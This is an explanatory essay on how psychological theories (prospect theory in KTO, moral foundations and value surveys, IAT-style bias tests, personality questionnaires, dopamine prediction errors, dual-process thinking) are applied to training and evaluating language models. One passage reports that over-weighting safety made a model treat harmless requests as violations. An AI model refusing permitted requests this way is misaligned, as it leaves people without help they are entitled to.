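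Other papers can make the inspiration look like an established claim. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists prospect theory as KTO's model of preferences and describes its training loss as asymmetric, although the default weights are equal. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the two weights "loss-aversion weights". Ethayarajh and colleagues were more careful, writing that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

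Testing the claim would require asking people about text. Researchers could have them use two chatbots, one that usually gives excellent answers but occasionally gives a terrible one, and another that always gives fairly good answers, and ask which they would keep. Varying the number of terrible answers would show how many excellent ones it takes to make up for each.

### How far the evidence on gambles extends

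Prospect theory describes choices about money well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the combined data, the original results replicated for 16 of the 17 questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that test the theory's predictions. These replication rates are far higher than the roughly 50% typical of psychology papers, although 77% of the effects in individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

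The least robust finding was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. It replicated in 73% of the tests across countries, and one comparison replicated in only 16% of countries. In that comparison, people were almost evenly split on both questions, so there was no clear preference to reverse. KTO's S-shaped curve corresponds to the reflection effect, so KTO kept the feature with the weakest support in this replication.

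The replication provides little direct evidence about loss aversion, because the 1979 questions didn't combine possible gains and losses in one gamble. Ruggeri and colleagues say their results don't answer all the criticisms of loss aversion. Critics often accept the experiments but dispute what they mean and where they apply. One alternative explanation is status quo bias. Someone who refuses to swap a mug for an equally good pen may feel the loss of the mug more than the gain of the pen, or may prefer to leave things as they are, and the replication can't show which.

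Loss aversion also varies between people, and 2.25 is only a median. Ruggeri and colleagues discuss a study in one country that tested for nine departures from standard economic theory. Most participants were not very good with numbers, and none showed all nine departures. A chatbot designer who applied the median to everyone would be assuming that people are equally loss averse, which even the research on gambles doesn't support.

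### If the weight on bad answers is wrong

The weights matter most when users disagree. Suppose a share p of users rate an answer good and the rest rate it bad. With the reference point fixed, these ratings make the answer more likely only if p × λ_D is greater than (1 − p) × λ_U, which gives

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

The shop's rule for flagging angry customers has the same form. With equal weights, an answer needs approval from more than 50% of users, but if λ_U is 2.25 and λ_D is 1, it needs more than 69%.

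Suppose users ask a chatbot about a rash. A specific answer that explains the likely causes gets 65% good ratings, and a vague one that only recommends seeing a doctor gets 75%. Training encourages both answers if good and bad ratings count equally, but if bad ratings count 2.25 times as much, it discourages the specific answer and encourages only the vague one. If users don't mind bad answers that much, the chatbot becomes vaguer than they want, and people who can't easily see a doctor lose the most.

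The weight on bad examples can also be too low. If 60% of users like an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, training with equal weights will encourage that answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving bad examples more weight may work better for preventing toxic output. How much more is a value judgment about harm, which a median from experiments with gambles can't settle. Equal weights involve a value judgment too, since they favour the majority when people disagree. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

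Experiments with other methods show that too much weight on safety can make a model less safe or less useful. In *BSO* (2026), a small model did best with a little extra weight on safety examples, but its safety and general quality collapsed at the highest weights. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that too much weight on safety made a model treat harmless requests as violations.

KTO's weights on good and bad examples, λ_D and λ_U, also correct for unequal numbers of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1 when they discarded 90% of the good examples, to make up for the imbalance rather than to model how people feel about gains. A product's weights therefore don't show what its designers assumed about loss aversion. The ratings may already reflect some loss aversion if users are more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. A designer who then set λ_U to 2.25 to reflect human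 psychology would be counting that loss aversion twice.

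## Human psychological tests used on language models

The theories described so far concern what people feel, what they are like and how they choose. Developers also give language models questionnaires and tests that psychologists wrote for people, and report the scores as the models' values, prejudices or personality. Some also use the lists of values from these tests to train models.

A developer who gives a language model a human psychological test assumes that the test works on people and that its scores mean the same thing when a model gives the answers. Research on human participants can support only the first assumption.

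### Two lists of human values

Moral Foundations Theory holds that people everywhere base their morality on a few intuitive concerns, which cultures weigh differently. Its first version, from 2004, had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 30-item questionnaire measures how much someone endorses each.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) classifies text using a refined version of the theory, which divides the circle into 19 values.

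Both lists now serve as sets of labels. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski, 2025) compared ways of detecting moral foundations in social media posts and found that models trained for the task did better than prompted general language models. As with emotion labels, doing better means agreeing more often with annotators who used the same list.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to 106 language models. Annotators had marked each question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers added up the answers to give each model ten scores. They sent about 31.8 million queries, which can make the scores very precise, but this method can't measure any value outside Schwartz's ten.

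*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) grades how well a response fits each of Schwartz's ten values, one at a time, from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". Privacy is not one of the ten, so the results contain no score for it. If a chatbot refuses to reveal a customer's address, the grader might mark the response neutral on all ten values or stretch "security" to cover it.

Results can also depend on which model does the grading. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used two language models to identify which of Schwartz's ten values appeared in 588 morals that people had drawn from stories and 392 that models had drawn. Google's Gemini found the values much more often than the other grader did. Both graders found them more often in the models' morals than in the people's, which may mean that models express common values more explicitly. But people's morals might also contain concerns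 that the ten values leave out and that this method therefore could not detect.

Developers can also train models on such scores. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) examines whether answers to value surveys can serve as training examples, and whether the effect of that training carries over from survey questions to more realistic situations. Such training leaves out anything the survey doesn't cover.

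This can happen even when a value, such as fairness, seems to be on the list. A manager asks two chatbots how to divide a $1,000 bonus between two cashiers, one of whom made three-quarters of the sales. One recommends $500 each, and the other recommends $750 and $250. Someone who cares about equality would call the even split fair, while someone who cares about reward for contribution would prefer the uneven one. If a developer rewards both answers equally for "fairness", the chatbot will learn to give whichever kind of answer scores better on something unrelated to fairness, such as politeness.

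### Whether the foundations hold across cultures

Psychologists had noticed this gap in Moral Foundations Theory, along with problems in the questionnaire. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for at least five foundations in 30 societies, although individual questions related to those foundations differently in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Another analysis concluded that scores on the same short version of the questionnaire were not comparable across 27 countries.

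Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the theory and the questionnaire. They split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution), which brought the number of foundations to six. They tried out 116 candidate statements in five countries, tested the best 50 on 3,902 people in 19 others, and kept 36.

The split between equality and proportionality looks justified, because people who scored high on one had only a weak tendency to score high on the other. The correlation averaged 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

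The six foundations fitted the answers reasonably well across the 19 countries, though one common measure of fit, at 0.896, was just under the usual minimum of 0.90. Comparing countries' average scores also requires that people who care equally about a foundation tend to give the same answers to its questions, wherever they live. Atari and colleagues estimated the typical answer to each question in each country, after allowing for how much people cared about the foundation. They accepted a foundation as comparable if no more than 25% of these estimates differed too much from those in other countries. Loyalty just passed, at 24.6%, but purity failed, at 39.5%.

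Countries seemed to differ most on purity, with average scores ranging from 2.51 out of 5 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. Some of that gap may come from people interpreting the questions differently. The statement that the body is like a temple, "housing something sacred within", was the least comparable purity item across countries, and answers to it were more closely related to authority than to purity.

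The foundations also grouped differently across countries. In American data, care and equality form one group and the other four foundations form another, which resembles the divide between liberals and conservatives. The same two groups appeared in Ireland and New Zealand, and a different pair appeared in Peru. In the remaining 16 countries, all six foundations formed a single group. An evaluation that gave a language model one score for each American group would therefore use a division that doesn't exist in most of these countries.

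*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the revised questionnaire to language models to test how consistently they represent the morals of different cultures. The paper lists fairness and liberty among the six foundations, but the questionnaire measures neither under those names, so a reader could easily think the models were scored on liberty.

Even the revised list has only 36 statements, and none of them concerns lying, privacy or harm to animals. A chatbot could therefore start giving out customers' addresses and still get the same score on all six foundations.

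*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that could identify moral foundations, such as loyalty and care, from a model's internal activity. This shows that the model distinguishes text about loyalty from text about care, which it would need to do to summarize a novel, but it does not show that loyalty guides the model's answers. The paper also describes studies which found that models adapt their moral reasoning to the apparent identity of the person asking, and that their scores vary little and relate only weakly to other measures.

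### What the Implicit Association Test measures in people

Many people who say they treat everyone equally still behave differently towards different groups. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) tries to detect such biases without asking about them. In one round of a test on race, a participant presses one key for Black faces and unpleasant words and another key for white faces and pleasant words. In another round, the words swap keys.

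The usual score is the difference between a person's average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. If someone averages 700 milliseconds in one round and 850 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, the score is 0.5. The rationale is that people can choose what to say about race but have much less control over differences of a fraction of a second in their response times.

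*The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (Replication Index, 2019), written by a critic of the test, argues that the test predicts behaviour only weakly. Replication Index says elsewhere that IATs are far from perfectly reliable. As with brain scans, low reliability makes any true correlation with behaviour look weaker.

Psychologists have argued for years about how well scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predict discrimination. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, published in 2009 by defenders of the test, found that it predicted behaviour between Black and white people better than their own reports did, with average correlations of about 0.24 for the IAT and 0.12 for self-reports. At those correlations, if two people were compared, the one with the higher IAT score would behave in the more discriminatory way about 58% of the time, and the one who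 reported more bias would do so about 54% of the time.

*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) concluded that the Implicit Association Test gives "little insight into who will discriminate against whom", and no more than asking people directly. The review covered outcomes as varied as interpersonal behaviour, policy preferences and brain activity. A correlation with brain activity, weak or strong, is poor evidence about discrimination because the same activity can accompany different mental processes, which is also why reverse inference is risky.

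Defenders of the IAT reanalysed the studies and replied that small effects can matter a great deal when they affect many people, or the same person many times. For example, an applicant with an 80% chance of passing each of five hiring stages has a 33% chance of getting the job. If bias lowers the chance at each stage to 78%, the chance of getting the job falls to 29%. Oswald's team answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that IAT scores still predict discrimination poorly in every analysis, including the defenders' own.

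Both sides can be right because, as with facial expressions, a link can be useful for studying groups but too weak for judging one manager. The argument about small effects also works only if the associations the test measures help cause the discrimination.

Changing people's scores on implicit measures may not change their behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed people's scores, but their effects on behaviour were generally trivial and were not explained by the changes in scores. Developers who lower a language model's score on a similar test should therefore check separately whether its decisions have changed.

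### From reaction times to word vectors

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) infers associations from reaction times, which language models don't have, so researchers had to replace that measurement. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan did this for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Their Word Embedding Association Test compares words by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

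Let X and Y be two sets of words to compare, such as men's and women's names, and let A and B be two sets of attributes, such as career and family words. For each name w,

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The test then adds up these differences for the two sets of names:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

Suppose each set contains one word. "Ben" has a similarity of 0.40 to "office" and 0.25 to "wedding", a difference of 0.15. "Julia" has similarities of 0.30 and 0.45, a difference of −0.15. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an S of 0.30, so the embedding links Ben with work and Julia with weddings.

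Researchers usually report an effect size, which is the average s for X minus the average s for Y, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the names. It measures how cleanly the two sets of names separate, but not how far apart they are in absolute terms. If every value of s were a tenth as large, the effect size would be the same.

*Bias in AI systems* reports that the test has revealed persistent gender and racial associations. These associations reflect how people use words, and a system trained on the same text may pick them up. They don't show how the system will treat a job application, and several studies of language systems have found little correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in the tasks the systems perform.

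### Asking a chatbot to sort words

Companies often keep their models' embeddings private. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, developed a version of the test that needs only a prompt. It gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about the office) − 1

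A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no overall bias, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. When GPT-4 sorted seven science and seven humanities subjects between "boy" and "girl", it gave five sciences to boys and five humanities to girls, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Bai and colleagues write that GPT-4 was 250% more likely to give science to boys, but the five sciences it gave to boys are 150% more than the two it gave to girls.

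One of their examples also doesn't match their formula. They give a score of 0.29 when Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words. Julia would then have three wedding words and one office word, and Ben would have four wedding words and six office words, so the score should be 3/4 + 6/10 − 1, or 0.35.

Eight language models tested on 21 stereotypes showed bias on 19 of them. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests, where it answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. But when it had to label 16 words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black".

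Such a result may not deserve the name "implicit". The human test relies on speed to catch responses that people can't easily control, while the prompt gives the model the whole task and lets it choose any answer. A person who filled in the same list on paper might be showing what they know about stereotypes rather than what they believe. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the models' scores with human scores, and say the results reveal nothing about conscious or unconscious states. They also don't necessarily want a model to score 0, since such a model might be unable to recognize a stereotype.

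The second test measures the models' decisions, which are closer to an employer's concerns. In one version, the model writes short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommends one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. Across the eight models, decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

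GPT-4 was much less biased when the researchers asked it about one person at a time instead of forcing it to choose between two. When asked this way, it approved of women studying science 91% of the time. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants should give more weight to the comparative result, while one who uses it to check each applicant against fixed requirements should test it on that task.

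Bai and colleagues also checked whether the word test predicts the decisions. They had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt, and found that the odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high at a word score of 1 as at a score of 0. If the probability of a biased decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

But the model's own word list was still in the conversation when it made its decision. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review that first appeared in 2025, points out that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones, which makes them consistent within a conversation even if they reflect no lasting trait. GPT-4 may have given Ben the management workshop partly because it had just written his name next to "management". This affects only the link between the word scores and the decision scores, since the models also made biased decisions when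 no word list came first. Larger models also had higher word scores but were no more biased in their decisions, which is another reason not to use one score in place of the other.

The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason before it answers lowers some of these scores. Because a model's scores can differ between settings, a developer should test it in the setting where people will use it.

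Other researchers have moved further from the original test. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) asks a model to comment on its own word choices and treats the comment as a measure of explicit bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) surveys methods based on word associations, written text and decisions. Tests of decisions require the fewest assumptions about minds when a company wants to know whom its software disfavours.

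### Personality scores that change with the punctuation

Researchers also give language models the kind of personality questionnaire that employers give job applicants. The model rates statements such as "I am an extrovert" on a scale, and the researchers score its answers as they would a person's.

Lin describes how easily models' answers change in response to alterations that don't affect a question's meaning. Models have produced different personality profiles depending on whether the answer options were labelled with letters or numbers, and on whether the scale ran forwards or backwards. In a study of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. By comparison, people who take a good Big Five questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart, get scores that correlate at 0.76 to 0.84.

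Some models also tend to agree with any statement, including both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every statement scores 4 and looks outgoing if all the statements describe extroverts. If half describe introverts, the researcher reverses those answers, so each 4 becomes a 2 and the average is 3. The score then depends on how the psychologists worded the questionnaire.

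The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no reverse-scored statements, so a model that agrees with everything will score high on all six foundations. It will endorse both equal incomes and higher incomes for people who work harder, and a researcher could mistake this for a rich and balanced morality.

Personality questionnaires work on people partly because the answers form groups. Someone who enjoys parties usually also talks to strangers, and psychologists use factor analysis to find sets of answers that rise and fall together. The Big Five came from such groups. According to Lin, several teams have tested whether language models' answers form the same groups, and found that the human pattern fits poorly. The total of a model's answers to the extraversion questions may therefore not measure any single tendency.

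Stable scores don't establish that a personality test is valid for a language model. GPT-3.5 gave steady Big Five results over about four months, but its training text probably included the questionnaire and many discussions of it. Scores can also differ from behaviour. One model rated itself low on extraversion but then wrote highly extraverted responses to open-ended situations. In conversations about practical tasks, chatbots' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with users' impressions of them, except on agreeableness.

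Methods designed for language models have worked better. When one team inferred values from models' free writing instead of their questionnaire answers, the results largely reproduced Schwartz's circle of values. Another team adapted the IAT to measure how positively or negatively models respond to 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the tone of the text the models later wrote. The failures may therefore come partly from the wrong instrument, and don't show that models lack consistent tendencies.

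### A favourable result and a stricter standard

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the more favourable conclusion that four models' answers to a survey generally met the standards psychologists use for people. The survey measured attitudes to shopping, not personality. Its 13 statements were about whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. The team collected 500 sets of answers from each model and compared them with those of 248 people.

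GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 passed every test of whether answers on the same topic go together, while LLaMA-2 failed some. But the models had given nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers had to create variety. They started each survey with a random answer to a randomly chosen question, then asked the model to predict each remaining answer from those already given.

This procedure could produce agreement by itself. If the random first answer is a 7 for "useful", a model that continues the pattern will probably give high numbers for the other questions about usefulness, and if it is a 1, low numbers. Across 500 runs, those answers will rise and fall together, as they would among people with real opinions. The result shows that the models have learned which answers usually go together, but it isn't evidence that they have an attitude to shopping.

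The comparison with people is also weaker than it sounds. The table shows how strongly each belief was related to the intention to buy, controlling for the other, and how much of the variation in that intention the two explained together.

| Respondent | Usefulness | Ease of use | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3% |
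| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4% |

Li and colleagues count the models' results as a match for people's because every relationship is positive and statistically significant. But the most important factor was ease of use for people and usefulness for all four models. A shop that surveyed the models instead of its customers would therefore spend money on usefulness when its customers care more about ease of use.

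Lin argues that research of this kind needs psychometric evidence of reliability and construct validity, as well as causal evidence that the thing a researcher changed produced the result. In one experiment, when researchers raised a product's price in the prompt, the model became more likely to buy it, up to a point. The model apparently inferred from the higher price that competitors charged more too, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of price.

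Lin also warns against treating many answers from one model as if they came from many people. Li and colleagues' 500 runs all used the same model, so they describe that model precisely under one procedure but can't show how a population of shoppers would vary.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. For a program that sorts customer complaints by topic, the developer only has to show that it is accurate and consistent. Calling a chatbot "conscientious" because of its score on a personality test requires evidence that the score reflects something in how the chatbot works and predicts what it does. If a shop only wants a chatbot that doesn't promise goods it can't deliver, it can test for this directly by giving several chatbots the same thousand customer requests and counting how often each one makes such a promise.

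## Theories of the brain used as templates for motivation and reasoning

Developers give psychological tests to language models after training, but theories of the brain can enter earlier, when designers decide how a system should learn and reason, or even what its goals should be. As with KTO, such a design may work even if the theory behind it is false, depending on what the designers borrowed from it.

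### Dopamine and prediction errors

A system that learns from rewards often has to wait for them. A chess program may make its losing mistake thirty moves before it loses. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s partly from psychologists' models of animal conditioning, deals with this delay. The system predicts its future reward at every step, and it learns from the prediction error, δ (delta):

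δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the total future reward that the system predicts from its current situation, V(next) is its prediction one step later, and r is the reward it receives in between. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. After each step the system adds a fraction of δ to V(now), so the prediction rises when things go better than predicted and falls when they go worse.

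Suppose a monkey hears a bell and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1, and assume that the monkey can't tell when the bell will ring.

| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before the monkey has learned anything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bell, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice after the bell, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

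In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in *Science* that some of the brain's dopamine neurons follow this pattern. In monkeys, these cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue that came before the juice instead of at the juice itself. When the juice was due but did not arrive, their firing dropped. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual interpretation, in which the dopamine signal carries the value of the reward and passes it on to the cue.

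In *Science* in 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the view that dopamine signals a reward prediction error. They proposed that animals look back from a reward and learn what tends to come before it. If a bell precedes every drop of juice but only one bell in ten brings juice, an animal predicting forward from the bell would expect juice 10% of the time, while one looking back from the juice would find a bell 100% of the time. The team reported that their model, ANCCR, fitted dopamine release in mice better than prediction error did. In one test, mice received sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience, whereas the prediction error should stay about the same when rewards are unpredictable.

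Later experiments added to the challenge. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. A mouse given 6 rewards in an hour, ten minutes apart, would then learn as much as one given 60 rewards, a minute apart. Standard models predict that more pairings of cue and reward in the same time produce more learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* finds that the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes precedes a reward depends on the time between trials. Temporal-difference models could reproduce this if γ changed with that time, but it is unclear why γ should.

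Defenders of forward prediction have evidence too. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a cue predicts a reward, then weakened the link by giving extra rewards. Extra rewards weakened it more when they came without warning than when a second cue signaled them, which they took as evidence against ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, so that a reward after either one helped preserve the original link. That could be right, but it needs an independent test of whether the animals confused the cues.

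Other researchers accept that dopamine signals prediction errors but doubt that these errors are only about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral cues go together, before any reward was involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting those cues as well as errors in predicting reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons with light during learning. The rats learned to associate the cues with what came next, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves.

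How well the algorithm works does not depend on what dopamine does. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a program that used temporal-difference learning, was playing backgammon at close to the level of the best humans several years before the 1997 paper.

The dispute matters to a designer who wants to use dopamine to measure what an animal or a person values. If Costa and colleagues are right, a rat's dopamine will also respond when an unexpected flash of light follows a meaningless tone, and a program that treats every response as reward will record the flash as something the rat values.

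The 1997 findings also don't show that people are reward maximizers, because learning from a signal is different from wanting it. A cashier whose parents praised her for returning lost wallets may now return them because she wants the owners to have their money back, and she would do it even if nobody found out. The word "reward" also covers more than one process. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, note that liking something and wanting it can be separated both chemically and anatomically, so a single scale from bad to good may merge different processes. Someone can keep scrolling through videos long after she has stopped enjoying them, and a recommendation system that treats each further video as a reward will learn what keeps her scrolling.

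### Mammalian drives as a starting point for machine values

The designer of a temporal-difference system still has to choose the reward, and some researchers would like to base that on the brain as well. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and conclude that designers might deliberately build in goals resembling ours. They suggest dividing human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and the products of several thousand years of social and cultural evolution.

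For the mammalian part, Sarma and colleagues use the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who proposed seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. An AI system would start with this rough picture of human values and refine it by watching and interacting with people. They argue that a more informative prior (the beliefs a learner starts with) would let the system learn from fewer examples. If it learns while acting in the world, it would also have fewer chances to do harm.

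The argument is sound if the prior is roughly right. Suppose a care robot has to learn whether an old man who shuts his bedroom door wants company or wants to be left alone. In fact he wants to be left alone. Each observation is three times as likely if he wants to be left alone as if he wants company, and the robot acts once it is 99% sure. It needs five observations if it starts at 50%, but only three if its designers' theory gives the right answer a 90% chance from the start.

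But "informative" only means that the prior commits the robot strongly to one view. Panksepp's panic/grief system concerns separation distress, so a designer might assume that people left alone are usually unhappy. If the robot starts out 90% sure that the man wants company, it needs seven observations instead of five. If it starts out 99.5% sure, it has already passed its threshold and will keep going in without observing anything. And if being left alone isn't on its list of things people want, the robot can't learn that he wants it, however much evidence it gets.

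A bad theory can also make the robot misread evidence, as the wrong human model did with the toasters. If the robot treats silence as a sign of grief, it will grow more certain after each quiet afternoon that the man is lonely.

How likely such errors are depends partly on who is right in a long argument between Panksepp and Lisa Feldman Barrett. Panksepp relied heavily on experiments in which electrically stimulating particular places deep in the brain made animals attack, explore or show signs of distress. The animals would also work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off, which he took as evidence that they felt something. Barrett and several colleagues replied in 2007 that a circuit for attacking is not a circuit for anger. An angry person may shout, sulk or smile politely, and a frightened rat may freeze or run, with a different circuit controlling each behavior.

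Siegel and colleagues found no clear bodily pattern for each emotion, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige report that combined analyses have found no stable pattern in the brain either. These findings favour Barrett's view, but less decisively than they seem to, because much of the human evidence comes from brain scans, which give a poor picture of the small, deep structures that Panksepp stimulated. Both sides can agree that mammals share circuits for defending themselves and caring for their young. It is unclear whether those circuits correspond to human emotions. The proposal also depends on a link between emotions and values, which Sarma and colleagues present only as a possibility.

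They also see doubts about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced as a key obstacle, and want a replication effort to come first. The caution is justified, since their 2017 proposal for such an effort cites Stephen Porges, whose polyvagal theory is disputed.

### Reverse-engineering social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, set out a more specific plan in a 2022 series of posts called *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He divides the brain into a part that includes the cortex and learns almost everything from scratch, and a "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate reactions and supplies the rewards. He wants researchers to work out how the steering part produces social instincts such as compassion, so that engineers could give a brainlike AI system a similar reward function.

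Genes can't contain a concept that a person has yet to learn. A baby may be born with a reaction to the sound of crying, but an adult can feel sorry for a friend after reading a two-line email. Something must connect the innate reaction to the learned idea "my friend is unhappy", and Byrnes considers finding that connection a central research problem. He doesn't propose copying every human instinct into AI, since people are also born with a capacity for envy and spite.

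TD-Gammon works regardless of how the brain learns, but Byrnes's plan depends on his account of the brain being at least roughly right. If evolution built much of our social behaviour into the cortex, a search of the hypothalamus and brainstem would find only part of it. The plan also assumes that future AI will learn roughly the way brains do. A compassionate reward function might have quite different effects in a language model that had first learned to imitate billions of pages of text.

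In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) discuss eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces, by combining neural networks trained on tasks, comparisons between species, and inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how the person goes about getting it. Brain recordings could rule out some explanations, but only if researchers know which signals represent value, and the dopamine dispute shows how hard that is to settle even in mice.

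The other proposals vary in how much theory they need. A detailed simulation of a whole brain would copy its cells and connections without anyone knowing what they are for, though Mineault and colleagues expect the simulation to take many years to develop and to run inefficiently. Reproducing only the brain's goals would need far fewer resources, but designers might leave out an essential detail. Mineault and colleagues therefore want research at several levels at once. They describe many of the proposals as embryonic.

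They also address the objection that people start wars and favour their own group. A direct copy of the brain would reproduce these faults, so they recommend copying only selected strengths, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This assumes that the strengths can be separated from the faults. If the same mechanism makes people loyal to their friends and unfair to strangers, an engineer can't copy one trait without the other. Someone also has to decide which traits count as faults.

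### Fast and slow thinking

Designers have borrowed theories of reasoning as well as motivation. The most popular one for reasoning distinguishes System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, from System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. Daniel Kahneman made these names famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber trained a program to play the board game Hex. A neural network suggested moves immediately, in the role of System 1, and a search through possible continuations improved on them, in the role of System 2. The network then learned to imitate the results of the search, which made the next search better. More recently, developers have applied the term "System 2" to language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. In *System 2 Attention*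 (2023), Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar had a model rewrite a question without its irrelevant parts and then answer the rewritten version.

In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticized the distinction between System 1 and System 2. The distinction groups four properties that need not occur together: whether a process is conscious, intentional, controllable, and effortful. If each property is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the theory uses two. An experienced cashier scans groceries quickly and with little effort, which sounds like System 1, but she does it on purpose and can stop whenever she likes. Melnikoff and Bargh found no good evidence that the properties usually occur together.

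Gordon Pennycook and four other researchers, including Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, replied in the same journal that serious dual-process theories no longer claim this. Evans and Stanovich define the slow kind of thinking by its use of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, and say the other properties often but not always accompany it. This is a good defence of their theory, but it doesn't help a designer who has borrowed the popular version, in which all the properties occur together.

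Fast thinking sometimes reaches the right answer without slow thinking having to correct it. In experiments by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys, people gave a first answer to a reasoning problem under time pressure and then had as long as they wanted to reconsider. Many who ended with the right answer had given it the first time.

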